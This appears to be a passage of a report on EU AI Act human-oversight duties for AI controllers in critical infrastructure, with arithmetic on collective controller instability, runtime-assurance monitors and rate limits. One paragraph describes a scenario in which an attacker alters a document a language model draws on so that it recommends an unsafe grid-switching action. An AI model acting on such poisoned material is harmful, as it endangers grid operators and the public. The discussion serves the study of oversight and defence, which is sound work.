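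Point 2 covers road traffic but not air traffic. Aviation has its own EU safety law, and only a few articles of the AI Act, not including Article 14, apply directly to high-risk AI in that field. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and the 2026 amendments extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law. If a European country adopted a tool like SMART, any duty of human oversight would therefore come from aviation rules.

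Share trading is also outside the list. In finance, the high-risk uses are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*. Trading agents fall under the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which require kill functions. Electricity trading comes closer to being covered, because the draft's electricity sector includes market operators and companies that store energy. A battery company's trading agent would be in a listed sector, but it would not meet the safety test if its only purpose was to make money.

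### What Article 14 requires

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the user to take. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, where appropriate and proportionate.

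Under clause (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour. Some weaknesses, like the one in BCOOLER's early networks, show up only in special tests, so a provider would have to run those tests and give overseers the results.

Under clause (b), overseers must be able to remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much, especially when a system gives recommendations. Staff who know this can still judge badly, so a record of how often they reject flawed suggestions is better evidence of good judgement than a training certificate.

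Clause (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. This ability does not help if the output itself is wrong, as with the alarms in the 2021 grid competition that named the wrong region.

Clause (d) lets overseers decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. How much this achieves depends on the infrastructure, because an operator can return a switch to its earlier position but can't undo a blackout.

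Clause (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Amazon could switch off its traffic planner, but if a controller balances a grid from second to second, something else has to take over the moment it stops. Halting the software in a state that is safe for the software may still endanger the grid, so a provider has to plan the fallback along with the button.

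### Duties of the organisation that uses the system

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

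Authority matters because an operator who has to find a manager before pressing the stop button may lose the few minutes available. The Act does not set a minimum number of staff or a maximum response time for infrastructure, so one person could be responsible for several systems at once.

Before a provider sells a high-risk system or puts it into service, it must declare that the system meets the requirements and register it, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Infrastructure providers assess their own systems, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies. A grid company has the duties of both provider and deployer if it builds its own controller or substantially modifies one it has bought. Regular retraining need not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for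 it in the original assessment.

### Whether a controller may act too fast for approval

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each infrastructure decision. The Act does include a rule of that kind for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The lack of such a rule for infrastructure suggests that legislators did not intend one.

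Sharma and Pursiainen, who work on automation and safety rather than law, conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. They point out that oversight may include built-in limits that the system cannot override. On this permissive reading, a controller that balances load within milliseconds can comply if people set its limits beforehand, watch its overall behaviour and can switch it off.

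A stricter reading relies on the requirement that oversight be effective. Overseers must be able to override the output in any particular situation, and a person can't do that if the controller has acted and caused harm before anyone notices. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" weakens this argument because it lets the form of oversight vary with the system. But oversight must still aim to minimise risk, and a stop button does little to reduce risk if people can only ever press it too late.

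One way to reconcile the two readings is to ask how much a controller can do before someone stops it. If it may shift at most $r$ megawatts per second and a person needs $t$ seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the largest possible shift is

$$r\,t$$

Suppose the operator needs 60 seconds to stop the controller and the grid can absorb an unexpected shift of 200 MW. A controller limited to 2 MW per second could shift at most 120 MW in that time, so the operator could stop it before it exceeded the grid's limit. At 10 MW per second it could shift 600 MW, and the stop button would offer little protection. The Act contains no such formula, but a provider could use one to show that its oversight works. No court has tested either reading against an infrastructure controller, because the duty does not yet apply.

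### When a decision passes to an uncovered system

The European Commission would treat several linked AI systems as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk. The same applies to groups of AI agents that coordinate their actions. This would prevent a provider from avoiding the rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. This approach is harder to apply when the systems belong to different companies and each has its own purpose.

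In one example in the draft, an AI system under human supervision forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, and the forecasts influence companies that trade electricity. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead these companies, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it classes the system as not high-risk because there is no direct link between the system and the harm.

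Suppose a grid company uses a high-risk system to detect instability. The system requests a cut in demand, and a data centre's controller selects computing jobs to pause. Electricity prices move in response, and a battery company's trading agent changes its bids. Article 14 requires people to oversee the detection system, but they cannot stop the data centre's controller or the trading agent. Other rules may cover each of those separately, but Article 14 does not require anyone to check what the three programs do together.

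Errors can also pass the other way, from an uncovered forecast into a covered controller. Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that input data is relevant and representative, but only where the deployer controls the data. If another company supplies the forecast, the overseers may see only a number that looks plausible.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the dates because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

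Systems already in use by the new date do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a grid company could install a controller in November 2027 and add identical ones in 2029 without any of them having to meet the Article 14 duties. Providers might put off a useful redesign to keep the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

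The Commission was supposed to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. It published a draft on 19 May, before the amended definition of a safety component became law. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples for companies, still refers readers to the draft. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could settle some of the questions about speed.

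A system that meets the official technical standards is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have little official detail on what effective oversight of a fast controller would involve.

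### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 for infrastructure. In December 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in several countries issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe measures in place. In 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, is working on voluntary guidance for AI in critical infrastructure.

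The CISA principles are broader than the EU duty in one respect, because an operator can apply them to any AI in its control systems without first deciding whether it is a safety component. The operator could use them for a cooling controller that probably falls outside Article 14, for example. But an American company that ignores them breaks no law unless another rule requires the same precautions. Binding US rules come mainly from sector regulators, such as FERC for the grid and the SEC for share trading.

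## How safe controllers fail together, and what can check them at machine speed

The EU's oversight duty applies to one system at a time, as do most tests that engineers run before putting a controller into service. Simple arithmetic shows how controllers that pass such tests can still fail as a group. The controllers in this example act without approval, and they can be learned or fixed-rule because only the size of their response matters.

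### Several controllers correcting one shortage

Suppose a grid is short of power by an amount $D$, and $N$ controllers owned by different companies can all see the shortage. Each one corrects a fraction $g$ of it, perhaps by cutting demand or discharging a battery, without knowing that the others are doing the same. Together they correct $NgD$, which leaves

$$(1 - Ng)\,D$$

They then read the new figure and respond again, so after $k$ rounds $(1-Ng)^k D$ remains. This shrinks towards zero only if $1-Ng$ lies between −1 and 1, which means

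$$0 < Ng < 2$$

The table uses $g = 0.3$. A negative figure is a surplus.

| Controllers | Shortage left after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 3 | 10% | almost none |
| 4 | −20% | almost none |
| 6 | −80% | 11% |
| 7 | −110% | 259% |

Seven controllers turn a shortage of 100 MW into a surplus of 110 MW, then into a shortage of 121 MW. None of them is defective, and each would pass any test run on it alone.

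The calculation assumes that all the controllers read the same figure at the same moment, respond in proportion to it, and do not read it again until their responses have taken full effect. It also assumes that nothing else changes the shortage and that no controller runs out of capacity. Real controllers can run out, so the swings would eventually stop growing, though perhaps not before they had done damage.

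Learning can make the problem worse. If a controller trains alone in a simulator, its best response is $g = 1$, which clears the shortage in one step. With two such controllers, the grid would alternate indefinitely between a shortage and an equal surplus.

Delay lowers the limit. If each controller acts on a reading that is one round old, the shortage $x$ follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - Ng\,x_{k-1}$$

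and settles only if $Ng$ is below 1. With $g = 0.3$, the largest number of controllers that can safely act together falls from six to three. With readings two rounds old, it falls to two. Even three controllers take a long time to settle after a one-round delay. They turn a 100 MW shortage into an 89 MW surplus before the swings die away.

Random timing helps if it makes the controllers take turns. If each one measures the shortage again before acting, the remaining shortage is $(1-g)^N D$, so seven controllers reduce it to 8 per cent of $D$ without overshooting. But each action has to take effect before the next controller measures the shortage, and there must be time for all seven to act. A backup power system that has to switch within a fraction of a second doesn't have that time.

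A shared coordinator could tell each controller to correct $1/N$ of the shortage, which would clear it in one round. If four of the seven failed to respond, 57 per cent would remain for the next round, so the correction would be slower but still stable. The coordinator does more harm if it counts too few controllers. If it counts three when there are seven, each corrects a third of the shortage, and the resulting surplus is 133 per cent of the original shortage, which is worse than with no coordinator. A trading halt on an exchange is a cruder form of coordination because it stops everyone.

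Each company could also choose a smaller $g$. If $g$ is 0.05, up to 39 controllers can act together without causing growing swings, but a single controller working alone would need 45 rounds to clear 90 per cent of a shortage.

### Failures that pass between two networks

In the arithmetic above, every controller keeps working. A well-known model covers the case in which parts of one network break and disable parts of a second. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues describe it in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; final version 2010), using the example of power stations that need computers for control and computers that need the stations for electricity. The model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of points, called nodes. Each node in A depends on one node in B, and each node in B depends on one in A.

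1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, along with their partners in B.
2. The gaps split A into pieces. Nodes outside the largest piece stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. These losses split B, whose cut-off nodes disable more partners in A.
4. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

Let $p$ be the share of nodes that survive the first step, $k$ the average number of links per node and $P$ the share still working at the end. In a single network with random links, a surviving node works if it has at least one link to the working core, which has a probability of $1 - e^{-kP}$. In the linked pair, it needs such a link in both networks:

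$$P_{\text{single}} = p\,(1 - e^{-kP}), \qquad P_{\text{pair}} = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

With four links per node, the equations give these results for very large networks:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in a linked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | none |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a working core until 75 per cent of its nodes are gone. The pair collapses when about 39 per cent are gone, and just before that point nearly a third of its nodes still work. Operators watching the share of working nodes would therefore get little warning. The pair needs an average of at least 2.46 links per node to keep any core, compared with 1 for a single network.

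Hubs, nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs lose this benefit in a linked pair of networks, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

Real infrastructures differ from the model in ways that usually soften the collapse. Their links tend to be local, and *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) shows that interdependence does not always make the collapse more abrupt, partly because local networks behave more like a regular grid of points than like random links. The two networks may also follow the same routes. Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, showed that the breakdown is gradual when shared links dominate and abrupt when unshared links do. According to the review *Explosive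 transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016), the layers of air routes between major US airports seem to share enough strong links to avoid an abrupt collapse.

A more basic objection is that failures in a power grid do not spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles from the one that failed. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues modelled this behaviour on the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014). The simulated grid broke down more gradually than in a simple contagion model, but it was also more vulnerable.

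They then linked the grid to a communication network, removed 5 per cent of the nodes at random and varied the number of links between the two networks. In one version the communication equipment had reliable batteries, and in another it tended to fail where the grid had cut off customers. In both, more links meant less damage, because a control centre could detect overloads and correct them. More links increased the damage only in a version where losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and cut off the customers at the matching point on the grid.

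This is good evidence against treating every link between infrastructures as a danger. But in the model of Korkali and colleagues, one control centre chooses all the corrections together, so the model leaves out the problem of seven companies correcting the same shortage.

### Risks from interacting AI agents

Consistent with the arithmetic, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) conclude in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that making each AI agent's decisions safe does not make the agents' collective behaviour safe. They cite John Rushby's distinction between two ways safe components can form an unsafe system. The components may interact in a way nobody foresaw, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known connection. The repeated voltage dips that triggered the counters in Virginia resemble the first case, and the obsolete flag that reached Knight Capital's eighth server resembles the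 second.

In one scenario from Darius and colleagues, a favourable forecast for renewable energy leads several electricity trading agents to buy. The price rises, so agents that follow trends buy too. The trade press reports the rise, and agents that read the news buy more, until a power station failure or a wave of profit-taking sends the price down. The scenario is hypothetical, though Darius and colleagues cite research that found herding among people in energy markets during crises. They accept that agents may follow a trend only briefly, but argue that even a short burst can do damage.

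Thapa and colleagues describe a different scenario, in which operators in a grid's control room use a language model for advice. An attacker alters a document that the model draws on, the model recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other programs then reuse the false information, which delays the repair. Because this failure spreads through shared data, a map of power lines and cables like the one Buldyrev and colleagues model would not show its route.

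### What people can and cannot supervise

A person watching one of the seven controllers would have to notice the swings, understand that they came from several companies, and act before the swings grew. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is hard for people even with a single controller. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which usually includes the emergencies.

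Her argument draws on earlier studies of vigilance, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms can do the monitoring instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarms fail. More alarms also divide operators' attention, which is why the French grid competition rationed them. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people, an operator cannot check each decision in real time.

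Taking back control is also hard. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency they have no time for that. Their skills also fade. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. She infers that someone who has only watched for months may perform like a beginner. This is plausible, but the studies did not test experienced operators who had stopped practising. If the grid were already swinging, an operator who was out of practice could act as an eighth controller, responding strongly to late readings.

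Bainbridge recommends regular hands-on control or practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she recommends not building the plant.

A later study, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), measured how well people judge automated advice. Participants steered a simulated ship away from collisions. A program recommended a turn, and they had eight seconds to accept it or choose another. The program was wrong in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. In the second of two experiments, participants followed correct advice 75.3 per cent of the time and wrong advice 56.6 per cent of the time. Showing them how confident the program was did not help.

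By the measure suggested earlier for SMART's reviewers, that is a difference of only 19 percentage points. The refusals also caused more wrong turns than they prevented. Obeying the program every time would have produced the right turn in 87.5 per cent of encounters, but at the recorded rates people chose it at most 71 per cent of the time. If those rates stayed the same, letting people refuse would help only if the program was right less than about 64 per cent of the time. The first experiment used 72 psychology students, and trained sailors might do better.

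Expertise gives some protection against wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experiment shows how strongly wrong advice can mislead experts, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice, because real systems may make fewer errors than the simulated one.

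Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations can also make them more willing to rely on it. In the experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, this option made participants 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm's recommendation over a person's. They also felt more confident in their answers and followed the algorithm's advice more closely than nearly identical advice from a person.

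In all three experiments the program only gave advice, so the results are evidence about prior approval. They are only indirect evidence about an operator who watches a controller act and has to stop it.

### A simple controller in reserve

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, was radioing him for the third time to recover when an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the jet up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor lets the main controller act freely until the system is about to cross a safety limit, then switches to a simpler backup controller. The main controller can be a person, a fixed-rule program or a learned one.

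The monitor has to step in before the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer stop. If $d$ is the distance to the limit, $v$ the speed towards it and $a$ the strongest braking available, the backup can still prevent a collision only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

The same condition applies to a power line. If a controller is raising the flow by 10 MW per second, and the backup can reduce that rate by 0.5 MW per second every second, the backup needs 20 seconds to stop the rise. The flow grows by another 100 MW in that time, so the backup must take over while the flow is still at least 100 MW below the limit.

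This design suits learned controllers because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. They can retrain the main controller every day, as Luo and colleagues did with BCOOLER, without repeating the verification. Engineers can also check the backup while the system runs instead of proving it safe in advance, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues do in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding.

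A design called Simplex switches fully to the backup controller. A safety filter usually makes the smallest change that keeps the main controller's command safe, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that filters can chatter, making rapid corrections back and forth, and that Simplex restricts the main controller to conditions from which engineers have certified that the backup can recover.

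Both designs depend on a model of how the system behaves, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is void if the real system departs significantly from that model. Other companies' controllers can cause such a departure. If seven companies each raise the flow on the same line by 10 MW per second, the flow will grow by another 700 MW in the 10 seconds before their backups stop it. A monitor that models only its own company's controller leaves room for just 100 MW.

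*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) offers one solution, in which each filter assumes that the other controllers will take the worst possible action. Each company would then leave 700 MW of room. This doesn't restrict the companies when the line is lightly loaded, and the paper argues that the assumption should matter mainly near the limit. But infrastructure often runs near its limits when people need it most, and every company would then hold back even if the other six were idle. The filter also needs to know how many other controllers there are and how much each can do.

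A monitor is also limited by what it can observe. For example, a company's monitor can measure the voltage at its own connection but can't read a competitor's plans. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) derives a bound on what any safety filter can achieve when it can observe only part of a system's state.

The backups can also interact, as they did in Virginia, because each protects only its own site. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar limitation in research on self-driving vehicles, where most safety checks concern the vehicle itself, such as whether it will hit something, and not whether a command leaves the wider task achievable. A check on a data centre's backup system would need to cover what the grid can absorb as well as what the computers need.

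### Rate limits on each controller and on the group

A rate limit is easier to verify than a backup controller because it needs no model of the grid. In the example of seven controllers, suppose each may correct at most 20 MW per round. The swings then grow only until they reach 70 MW in each direction, half of the 140 MW that the seven can move together. In general, if each controller may move $c$ per round, the swings level off at

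$$\frac{Nc}{2}$$

The limit keeps the swings from growing without end but does not stop them. It also slows the response to a real emergency, since a lone controller would need at least five rounds to correct 100 MW.

A limit that is safe for one controller may be unsafe for several. If an operator needs $t$ seconds to stop the controllers and the grid can absorb an unexpected shift of $H$, each controller may move at most

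$$r \le \frac{H}{Nt}$$

per second. With the 60 seconds and 200 MW from the earlier stop-button example, a single controller could safely move 3.3 MW per second, but each of seven could move only 0.48. Somebody therefore has to set a limit for the whole group and divide it, and revise the shares when a new controller joins. Amazon's planned limit on removing capacity has no such total.

### Adding controllers in stages

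Engineers who install controllers one at a time can find the limit before they cross it if they record overshoot separately from average performance. With $g = 0.3$, one controller leaves 70 per cent of the shortage, two leave 40 per cent and three leave 10 per cent. A team that looked only at these figures might install four more at once. Adding just a fourth produces a 20 per cent surplus, although the swings still die away quickly. This overshoot is the first warning, and the team should stop adding controllers when it appears, even if average performance is still good.

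Staged rollout works when one company owns all the controllers. Google, for example, updates Autopilot one cluster at a time. If seven companies each run a careful trial in the same month, each may see good results while the others' controllers are off or running only at small scale. The grid operator would have to schedule the trials and include one with all seven running.

Thapa and colleagues recommend a related precaution they call bounded deployment, which restricts what an AI system may do and connect to, requires human approval for some steps, and keeps a way to undo changes. Restricting a controller to a small part of the load reduces its $g$, but this stops helping once many other companies do the same.

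### What an independent monitor would need

A monitor run by the grid operator could detect what each company misses: alternating shortages and surpluses that keep growing. It would not have to identify a faulty controller, since none is at fault. If it signalled all seven controllers to halve their response, $Ng$ would fall from 2.1 to 1.05, and the next round would leave only 5 per cent of the imbalance.

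The command has to arrive before the swings become dangerous, and the companies have to agree in advance that their controllers will obey it. The monitor also needs its own sensors and software, unlike the backups at Amazon and in British air traffic control.

In the same event, one company sees its controller correct 30 MW of a 100 MW shortage. It expects a shortage of 70 MW to remain, but measures a surplus of 110 MW. The company can infer that something else accounted for the other 180 MW, but not whether it was six similar controllers, one large power station or a sudden fall in demand. Each would call for a different response next time.

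A learned controller that retrains on this data may overestimate the effect of its own actions sevenfold, because its records show the grid moving by 210 MW when it corrected 30 MW, and so cut its response to a seventh of the shortage. If all seven controllers learn this, the swings stop. But if six of them later go offline during an emergency, the remaining one will correct only a seventh of the shortage and leave the rest for the next round.
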